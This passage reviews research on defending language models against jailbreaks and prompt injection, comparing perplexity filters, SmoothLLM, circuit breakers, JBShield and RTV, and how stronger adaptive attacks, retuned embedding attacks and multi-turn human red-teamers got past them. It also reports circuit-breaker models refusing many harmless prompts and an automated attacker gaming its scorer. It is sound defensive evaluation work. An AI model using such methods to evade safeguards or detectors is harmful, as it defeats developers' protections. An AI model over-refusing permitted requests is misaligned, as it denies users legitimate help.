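PAIR is a good test of both defenses because its prompts are ordinary prose, which has low perplexity and still makes sense after a few characters are changed. Robey and colleagues included PAIR in the 2024 version of their paper, using the JailbreakBench requests. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's ASR from 82% to 47%, while a perplexity filter reduced it only to 81%. Each defense reduced GCG's ASR on the same model from 58% to 1%.

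Chao and colleagues tested more attacks on JailbreakBench, with these results among others:

| Attack | Model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 69% | 69% | 55% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% | 5% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 19% |
| Hand-written template | Vicuna | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Hand-written prompt plus random search | Vicuna | 89% | 88% | 68% |
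| Hand-written prompt plus random search | Llama 2 | 90% | 73% | 0% |
| Hand-written prompt plus random search | GPT-4 | 78% | 70% | 56% |

The evaluators concluded that the perplexity filter works only against GCG, but it also stopped most of the PAIR prompts for GPT-3.5, and it isn't clear why. SmoothLLM did better, and on Llama 2 it stopped the random-search attack completely. These tests were static, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

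The random-search results are surprising because Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero ASRs for that attack. They used requests from AdvBench, while Chao and colleagues used their own requests and a different judge. Robey and colleagues also tried 30 combinations of N and q and plotted the best result, whereas Chao and colleagues fixed N at 10 and q at 10%. Choosing settings by their test results is the pitfall that Arp and colleagues call biased parameter selection. It probably mattered little for GCG, because many settings stopped it, but it could matter more for an attack that is harder to stop.

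Other attacks gave similar results. The automated attack in *PAPILLON* (2024), which writes fluent prompts, kept a high ASR against the two-feature classifier of Alon and Kamfonas and lost only a little against SmoothLLM. In *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), perplexity filters had no effect on another fluent attack. SmoothLLM's character insertions weakened that attack, but its swaps appeared to make it more successful, partly because the judge classified some gibberish responses as unsafe. This kind of error makes SmoothLLM look worse than it is. Robey and colleagues had seen a similar one when their judge counted the model's confused replies to heavily altered prompts as jailbreaks.

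SmoothLLM's four designers also worked on PAIR and JailbreakBench, so they helped publish much of the evidence of SmoothLLM's limits. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that perplexity filters and SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success much less than GCG's.

### What is wrong with a self-generated attack set

Teams that test a defense often have to generate their own attacks, because an adaptive attack on a new defense cannot come from an existing collection, and in 2023 there were few collections. This becomes a problem when nearly all the prompts come from one method that was not adapted to the defense. However many prompts there are, they share that method's peculiarities, and a defense can score well by relying on them.

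GCG suffixes look like gibberish, which a perplexity filter detects, and they stop working after small changes, which SmoothLLM exploits. Neither property is related to whether a request is harmful. A test that mostly uses GCG suffixes therefore measures how well a defense recognizes or disrupts GCG.

The mix of attacks can then determine the overall ASR. In the JailbreakBench test by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM let through 1% of GCG attacks and 47% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna. A test with nine GCG prompts for every PAIR prompt would give an overall ASR of 5.6%, and an even mix would give 24%. Reporting each attack separately, as Robey and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

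Robey and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to their defense. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random changes and voting don't provide, so the researchers optimized suffixes against a similar system that changes tokens instead of characters, then used those suffixes on SmoothLLM. The new suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. But the adapted attack was still a search for a suffix, and PAIR had already done better without adapting to SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues themselves recommended that future attacks use meaningful text.

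Perplexity filters influenced later attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a constraint that attacks must now meet in practice. Several newer programs search for suffixes that read like normal text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 prompts from five suffix attacks, most of them designed to be fluent, with 1,012 harmless prompts.

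Each detector's score is how often it rates a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity over the whole prompt scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. This was by design, because the harmless prompts were chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. These scores therefore do not show how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filters still scored between 0.77 and 0.91.

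Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a detector that looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token. It scored between 0.82 and 0.91. Their attack set is more varied than those of 2023, but every attack in it is still a suffix. They acknowledge this limit, and also that an attacker might design suffixes that avoid the rise in uncertainty.

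## Circuit breakers and the poorly tuned attack

Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM did well in early tests that relied mostly on GCG. Circuit breakers, a defense from June 2024, underwent a much broader test with nine attacks, some of which needed access to a model's weights and internal activity. Most of the attacks rarely succeeded. But two other researchers showed the following month that the testers had tuned one of the strongest attacks badly.

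### How circuit breakers work

A model trained to refuse can still produce harmful content once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop the harmful response itself by disrupting the internal activity behind it. They reasoned that this activity does not depend on which prompt led to the response, so the defense should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

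Their main method, representation rerouting, retrains the model on two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and responses written by an uncensored language model, excluding any that closely resemble the HarmBench requests used in the later test. The second contains ordinary conversations and the XSTest prompts, which the model should handle as before. The team added refusals to the second set for Llama 3, because that model already refused most harmful requests. They also found it useful to delete harmful requests from the first set and keep only the responses, so that training dealt with what happens after a refusal fails.

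During training, the team compares the model with an unchanged copy of the original. Both process the same text x. Let h₀(x) be the internal activity of the original at a chosen layer, and h(x) that of the model in training. Each is a long list of numbers, or vector. The training reduces two quantities:

Rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))), for harmful text

Retain loss = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖, for harmless text

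The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the rerouting loss therefore turns the activity on harmful text away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The retain loss penalizes any change on harmless text. At step t of T, the total is:

Total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here α is a constant. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start of training, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. The 150 steps took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

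The retrained model still refuses most harmful requests in the usual way. If an attack gets it to begin a harmful response, the response tends to turn into gibberish.

### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues retrained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested them on HarmBench requests. They used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand. These are some of the attack success rates (ASRs):

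| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Changes to the input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changes to the internal activity | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
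| Average of all nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The retrained models scored almost as well as the originals on standard tests of ability. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The team also measured false refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

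The comparisons were also better than in most papers. A version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG beat circuit breakers on GCG, with an ASR of 7.8%, but its ASR averaged 31.7% overall and it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and used them to stop harmful responses. On Llama 3, the better probe had an average ASR of 6.8% over plain requests and four attacks, against 3.1% for circuit breakers, with the same rate of false refusals. The probe therefore provided most of the benefit with a much simpler method, although the attackers in this comparison did not try to fool it.

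Zou and colleagues called circuit breakers "attack-agnostic" and said that they had moved away from the usual cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. They limited the claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. They described the attacks on embeddings and internal activity as stand-ins for the worst an attacker could do, so the claim depended heavily on the results of these two attacks.

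### A better-tuned attack

A language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding. GCG has to search for actual tokens, but an embedding attack uses gradients to adjust the vectors directly until the model is likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any text, which makes the attack much more powerful than GCG. However, it works only for someone who runs the model on their own computer.

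In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding attack on the two models that Zou and colleagues had released, with the same judge. Schwinn had led the paper that Zou and colleagues cited for this attack. The original version turned out to be very sensitive to its learning rate, which sets how far the vectors move at each step. Schwinn and Geisler switched to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient and changed the starting point. Neither change increased the computation the attack needed, and they did not tune the new settings. They then scored several responses per request instead of one, which raises the ASR of almost any attack.

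| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Same, with several responses scored | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original result because it still allows one response per request. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which tests a later defense, treats the 100% result as part of the standard that new defenses of this kind should meet.

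The automated judge might explain some of the increase. Zou and colleagues corrected its verdicts by hand, which lowers the ASR if the judge misclassifies harmless text as a jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, warns that the gibberish from circuit breakers may make such errors more common. In an informal test of embedding attacks on the retrained Llama 3, with only 50 requests, the judge's uncorrected verdicts gave an ASR of about 50%, and the tester attributed the difference from the published 9.6% to the judge. The Mistral result looks more reliable. *attacking circuit breaker*, an undated personal replication, used the automated judge and found an ASR of 18.3% for the original attack on that model, which is close to the published figure and far below 57.2%.

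Schwinn and Geisler conceded that the attack is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text, and that the improved attack completely broke the undefended models. The re-test therefore shows that circuit breakers did not stop this attacker, but it does not show that they are useless against weaker ones. The attack has limited practical importance even for open models, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply. But Zou and colleagues had offered the embedding attack as evidence about the worst case, and their figures were far too low for that purpose.

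### How to notice a poorly tuned attack

The embedding attack's low success rate should have been a warning. The attack could change the vectors without limit, so Schwinn and Geisler argued that its near-total failure was more likely due to a faulty attack than to a robust model. Researchers testing image classifiers used the same check, which also applies here because embeddings, unlike text, are continuous.

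A very similar case involved AI-Guardian, a defense for image classifiers. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by up to twice the full range of brightness. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the picture with a different one. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) identified the low success rate as a sign of a faulty attack, then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with much smaller changes.

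Zou and colleagues had some reason to trust their attack, because it succeeded on 92.1% of requests to one undefended model and 80.4% to the other. But settings that work on one model may fail on another, and retraining can change how a model reacts to small changes in its input, so a tester should tune the attack again on the defended model. The 80.4% success rate was also rather low for an unlimited attack on a model with no added defense.

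Carlini and colleagues recommend other checks that could catch such problems. One is to plot the attack's loss, the quantity it minimizes, at every step. The loss should mostly fall, and if it does not, a smaller step size may help. Another is to confirm that an attack with many steps does better than one with a single step, and that allowing larger changes never lowers the success rate. These checks take little compute, but researchers often skip them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that most teams had neglected the published guidelines because they were hard to apply, and proposed tests that detect failing attacks automatically.

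### Human attackers and longer conversations

An attacker who can send only text can still hold a conversation. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reported what happened when experienced red-teamers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, attacked four defenses through a chat interface. All four protected Llama 3 8B. Besides circuit breakers, they were:

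- LAT (latent adversarial training), which trains a model to withstand direct changes to its internal activity.
- DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful response.
- Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other methods. Zou and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0% for every attack on it except the embedding attack, which reached 7.9%.

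The team used 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and could send as many messages as they liked. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o all judged it successful. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three open models.

| Defense | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
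|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |

(The 51.7% matches the re-test of the embedding attack only by coincidence.)

Cygnet matched or beat plain circuit breakers on every attack in the original paper, but human attackers broke it more often. A lower ASR on automated attacks therefore did not predict a lower ASR against people. The comparison is not exact, because the red-teamers reached Cygnet through an API and may have used a different system prompt from the one in the original tests.

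Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results too directly. The people had more time and several turns, while the automated attacks sent one message. The automated attacks also ran at HarmBench's default settings, so some of them may have been poorly tuned too. Nobody attacked the undefended Llama 3, so the study shows that people can often get past circuit breakers, but not how much harder circuit breakers made the model to jailbreak.

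In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers against Crescendo, an automated attack in which a second language model leads the conversation gradually from harmless questions toward a harmful request. Over ten harmful objectives with up to 20 attempts each, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. With so few attempts, the ten-point gap could be partly chance, and the judge made mistakes, so both figures are approximate. Still, the reduction is much smaller than in the original evaluation, where the success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

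To find out why circuit breakers failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the circuit breaker training data to train probes that distinguish the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless responses. The probes were over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then ran the probes on the final, harmful responses of five successful Crescendo conversations. The more of the conversation the model had in view, the fewer parts of the response the probes classified as harmful. This suggests that circuit breakers failed because harmful responses in a long conversation look different internally from the training examples. It would also undermine the original assumption that the activity behind a harmful response does not depend on the prompt. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other difference between the conversations and the training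 data.

### Which claims hold up

Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-test. Their paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held that December, still gives 15.7% and 9.6% for the embedding attack. *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, on Gray Swan's website, calls circuit breakers "the first adversarially robust alignment technique".

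That description is too strong, but circuit breakers do stop most standard single-turn attacks. Li and colleagues confirmed this with their six automated attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a program that generates many GCG-style suffixes on a Llama 2 model retrained with circuit breakers. With 200 suffixes per request, the program succeeded on only 10 of 520 AdvBench requests. But the researchers had developed the suffixes on the original Llama 2, so this was not an adaptive attack.

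The claim about unforeseen attacks has not held up. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang et al., 2024) changed the goal of the suffix search so that it also suppressed refusals. The resulting suffixes, optimized on Llama 3, succeeded on 25% of requests against circuit breakers, ten times the rate for GCG in the original paper. This result matters more in practice than the embedding attack because the finished attack is ordinary text input. The 2025 re-test of twelve defenses reached 100% success against circuit breakers. The multi-turn results do not refute the original paper's claim, which covered only single-turn conversations, but they show that it leaves out the way most people use chatbots.

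The claim about ordinary ability holds up fairly well, though the result depends on which version of the model is tested. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured the released Llama 3 model at 7.20 on MT-Bench, against 6.44 for the original, a surprising gain for safety training. (A different judge graded the answers, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.) When the researchers retrained the model with the official recipe, it scored 0.18 below the original, and they did not find out why. The loss is small, but testing only the released model may make the method look better than it is.

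False refusals are more common than the original test suggested. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) tested the released Llama 3 model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Some of Li and colleagues' red-teamers also reported that certain words triggered gibberish even in answers to harmless medical questions.

In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one reader asked whether refusing such odd prompts was really a flaw. A critic of the method replied that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it more cautious, so the gain in robustness looks less impressive when false refusals rise this much. The critic still considered circuit breakers a major step forward. Both refusal rates are useful, since WildChat is closer to ordinary traffic and OR-Bench covers prompts near the boundary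 between harmless and harmful. A company whose users often ask about medicine or security should give more weight to OR-Bench.

Researchers still build on the method. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses rerouting in a defense meant to make a model's failures less useful to attackers. It warns that a model might learn to change its internal activity on harmful text without becoming much less likely to produce that text. In that case, the rerouting loss would fall during training, but the model would be no safer.

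## JBShield and an adaptive test that was too weak

Circuit breakers change a model's internal activity to stop harmful responses, whereas JBShield mainly reads that activity to recognize jailbreak prompts. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) reported an average detection accuracy of 0.95 and a drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues presented the work that August at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Unlike many earlier teams, they ran adaptive attacks on their own defense, and on one model every attack failed. In May 2026, two other researchers got past the detector on that model in about half of their attempts.

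### How JBShield works

The method assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues record this activity at the last token of harmless prompts, plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks. The toxic direction is the main direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and the jailbreak direction is the main one in which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful requests. They take each direction from the layer of the model where its two kinds of prompts differ most.

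For a new prompt x, let hₜ(x) and hⱼ(x) be the activity at the two layers. The detector computes two scores:

Toxic score = cos(hₜ(x) − average for harmless prompts, toxic direction)

Jailbreak score = cos(hⱼ(x) − average for harmful prompts, jailbreak direction)

JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A second component then adds the toxic direction to the model's activity and subtracts the jailbreak direction, which should make the model respond safely.

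Requiring both signals should reduce false alarms, because an odd but harmless prompt may set off only the jailbreak signal. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 850 jailbreak prompts in which they replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. The detector wrongly flagged 3% of them on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3, but 81% on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. They write that performance on those two models "slightly declined". Requiring both signals also means that a jailbreak gets through if either score is too low.

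### Calibration on the attack under test

The main experiment covered five open models and nine attacks, including GCG, PAIR, hand-written prompts from the internet, and requests translated into Zulu. Zhang and colleagues generated 32,600 jailbreak prompts from AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, and took harmless prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions.

The accuracy reported in the JBShield paper appears to be the share of jailbreak prompts that a detector caught. Several rival detectors have an accuracy of 0.00, but the test used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, so even a detector that flagged nothing would have had an ordinary accuracy of 0.50. False alarms affect only the other reported measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and JBShield's F1 score averaged 0.94.

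For each attack on each model, the team calibrated the detector on 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks made with that attack, then tested it on other prompts from the same attack. The 0.95 is therefore an average over 45 separately calibrated detectors, each tested on the same attack used to calibrate it. This is a form of data snooping, because a company using the detector does not know which attack the next prompt will use.

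A company could run all nine detectors and block any prompt that at least one of them flagged, but the false alarms would add up. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, and their errors were independent, the nine together would flag 37%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on attacks it had not seen, though only on Mistral. It still scored above 0.84 in most cases, so calibration on the attack being tested does not explain all of its success. The exception was Puzzler, an attack that gives the model indirect clues instead of the request itself. Accuracy there was about 0.75, but F1 fell below 0.2, which the team attributed to false alarms.

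JBShield did worse in a later study. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite PAIR prompts with new framings and goals. JBShield's accuracy on the rewritten prompts was between 0.59 and 0.75 on eight models. On Vicuna 7B, its accuracy was 0.91 on the original PAIR prompts and 0.60 on the new set, while on Llama 3 it barely changed. Farzam and colleagues were proposing a rival detector and have not released the full set. The new prompts may also be harder, so calibration is not the only possible explanation.

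A better design leaves out one family of attacks during training, tests on that family, and repeats this for every family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for attacks that try to extract a model's system prompt. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the families left out, with no false alarms. Even this result could overstate how well the detector would catch new attacks if the four families resemble one another. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that another detector, GradSafe-Adapt, does much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

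The team also chose the number of calibration prompts by comparing detection scores on Mistral, and the scores for the chosen number reappear in the main results. This is biased parameter selection, but it made almost no difference, because 20 prompts of each kind would have given a slightly higher average than the 30 the team used.

### The designers' own adaptive test

For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues modified three existing attacks to take the two signals into account, and generated 50 prompts per model with each. The last row of this table comes from a different experiment in the same paper, in which they ran ordinary GCG against the defended models:

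| Attack | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted AutoDAN | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted GCG | 14% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Adapted LLM-Fuzzer | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 36% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer both use a language model to help rewrite prompt templates.)

Zhang and colleagues concluded that JBShield had "exceptional robustness". But the version of GCG adapted to the defense was less successful than ordinary GCG on Mistral and Vicuna 7B. An attacker who knows about a defense can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does clearly worse is probably a poor test of the defense. The comparison is not exact, because the ordinary GCG result is for the full defense and the paper is unclear about which component faced the adapted attacks. The text says they targeted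 the mitigation component, while the table's caption names the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in some tests of image classifiers. An attack can optimize a quantity that predicts success so poorly that the attack may fail even if the search works perfectly. Nobody can check whether this happened with JBShield, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish the formula for their adapted attacks. They also did not report how often these attacks succeeded on the undefended models, which would have shown whether the attacks worked at all.

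The conference's evaluators gave the paper a badge for reproduced results, but the badge doesn't cover the adaptive test. In the reproduction appendix, Zhang and colleagues list three claims for others to check, which concern the meaning of the two directions, the detection accuracy, and the fall in ASR from 61% to 2%.

### The re-test

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar attacked the defense on Llama 3 8B, where the original adaptive attacks had all failed. They assumed a white-box attacker who also knows the detector's directions and thresholds. They counted an attack as successful if the defense did not stop it and the response was unsafe. To assess whether responses were unsafe, they used the same automated judge that Zhang and colleagues had used for most attacks.

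Across five attack settings, the ASR against the detector averaged 46.2%, with a maximum of 53.4%. Against the full defense, it ranged from 23.5% to 30.7%. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. For example, the 53.4% represents 47 successes among 88 candidates, from 100 requests. When every request is counted, the average against the detector is 42.8%.

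Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind and attacked it again. The ASR against the detector varied from 43.6% to 64.1%, with no clear trend, so the weakness does not come from an unlucky choice of calibration prompts. But they ran a new attack against each version, so they did not test whether a prompt made for one calibration works on another. That would matter to an outsider without the company's calibration data.

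Their failed attempts are as informative as the final result. Ordinary GCG did not get past the detector for them either. An early version of their own attack never exceeded 6.1%, and a second version ranged from 0% to 50% depending on its settings. If they had stopped after the early version, they would have confirmed the original claim. Papers that break defenses usually present only the attack that finally worked, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is one reason designers' own adaptive tests fall short.

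### The proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar also propose a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, the main difference between a model's activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely the activity aligns with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It then computes how far f is from the typical list for harmless prompts, and how far it is from the typical list for plain harmful requests:

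d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for one kind of prompt, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together. RTV flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold. It lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, so it avoids JBShield's calibration problem.

Its headline result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.99. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of legitimate prompts flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random legitimate prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reported the same metric for perplexity filters.

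This average over all thresholds can hide weaker detection at low false-alarm rates. When Derya and Sunar allowed 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 attacks, but at 1% it caught only 81% of them. At the 5% rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them.

More importantly, the 164 attacks were designed to defeat JBShield, not RTV, so the 0.99 comes from a static test. Derya and Sunar had also studied prompts from this attack and designed RTV around a pattern they saw in them.

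They ran two adaptive attacks on RTV, each on 100 requests, and the more successful one had an attack success rate of 7%. This was a better test than JBShield's original one. They published the formulas and reported that the attacks overcame the model's refusals about 95% of the time, so it was the detector that stopped them.

The estimate of how many search steps it takes to attack RTV is less convincing. The attack took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. But most attempts failed at or near the 600-step limit, while the successful ones took 181 steps on average. Derya and Sunar did not report results with a higher limit.

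Both adaptive attacks were also variants of GCG, although RTV does worst against other attacks. With 50 prompts per attack and 5% false alarms allowed, it caught these shares of the standard attacks on Llama 3, shown beside the original results for JBShield:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts from the internet | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
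| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Zulu translation | 99% | 100% |

RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts, which anyone with access to a chatbot can generate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests against the undefended Llama 3. If 42% of those successes also got past RTV, the ASR would be about 13%, nearly twice the 7% of the strongest adaptive attack. This estimate is rough, since successful prompts may be easier or harder to detect than failed ones, but it suggests that 7% is not the worst case.

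Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because an attacker must overcome the model's refusal while keeping its internal activity similar to that for a harmless prompt, and these aims conflict. That may be true of GCG-style suffixes, but PAIR prompts seem to avoid much of the conflict because they already produce activity close to what harmless prompts produce. Derya and Sunar acknowledge this weakness, and they also note that they tested only one model and did not try attacks on the input embeddings.

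Derya and Sunar were right to attack their own defense. But designers tend to think of the attacks they built the defense to stop, and they have little incentive to keep trying after an attack fails. An adaptive attack is therefore little evidence that a defense works until the designers show that the attack is strong. At a minimum, it should work on the undefended model and do at least as well as ordinary attacks on the defended one. The adapted GCG attack on JBShield appears to fail the second check, and the attacks on RTV may fail it too once PAIR is included.

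## Twelve defenses attacked again in 2025

Circuit breakers and JBShield both did much worse when outsiders attacked them, but two cases are too few to show whether the problem is common. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and smaller groups published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a re-test of twelve defenses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. USENIX Security accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

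Only two of the twelve defenses target jailbreaks and the other ten target prompt injection, so there is less evidence on jailbreaks than the headline suggests. The prompt injection results depend less on a judge, though, because a program can often check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

### The defenses

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in four different ways:

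- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. RPO (robust prompt optimization) searches for a protective prompt that stops a collection of known attacks.
- Three retrain the model. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity behind harmful responses, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions inside the data it processes.
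- Four are filters that look for injected instructions: Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, the open-source PIGuard, and a detector from the company Protect AI.
- Two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a second model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags the text if the agent still takes any of the same actions.

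Of the twelve defenses, RPO and circuit breakers are the two designed to stop jailbreaks. Two members of the team had written about other defenses in the set. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff wrote a guide to prompt sandwiching.

### The attacks

In every attack in the study, the attacker repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results, and used the best prompts to write the next batch. For each defense, the team chose the kinds of attack it expected to work best.

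The gradient attack was GCG, and the team used it only on RPO because it considers gradient attacks on text unreliable.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for up to five attempts. It runs 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. It also receives the part of the original paper that explains the defense. Against Data Sentinel, the early attempts all scored poorly, but then a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked reliably. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped too early and declared the defense secure, as Derya and Sunar could have done with JBShield.

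In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight new versions at a time, and a critic model grades the results from 1 to 10. A program stores the best and most varied attempts for the next round. The search stops after 800 queries.

Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see what the agent did after each attempt but did not know whether a defense was present.

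None of these methods was fundamentally new. Nasr and colleagues argue that existing ideas are enough if the attacker applies them carefully, and they noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks the search found.

Automated attackers can also learn to raise their scores without defeating the defense. In the test of StruQ, the attacker did this by repeating a string many times, which exploited a general tendency of language models rather than a weakness in the defense. The team therefore checked all successful attacks by hand. This check matters most for the two jailbreak defenses, because the score that guided those attacks included the output of HarmBench's classifier. An attacker trained on a classifier's output may learn to fool the classifier instead of jailbreaking the model.

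### The results

Seven of the defenses can protect any model, and the table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the search.

| Defense | Meant to stop | Fixed or original attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | – | 98% |
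| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 3.8% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
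| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | near 0% | over 80% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

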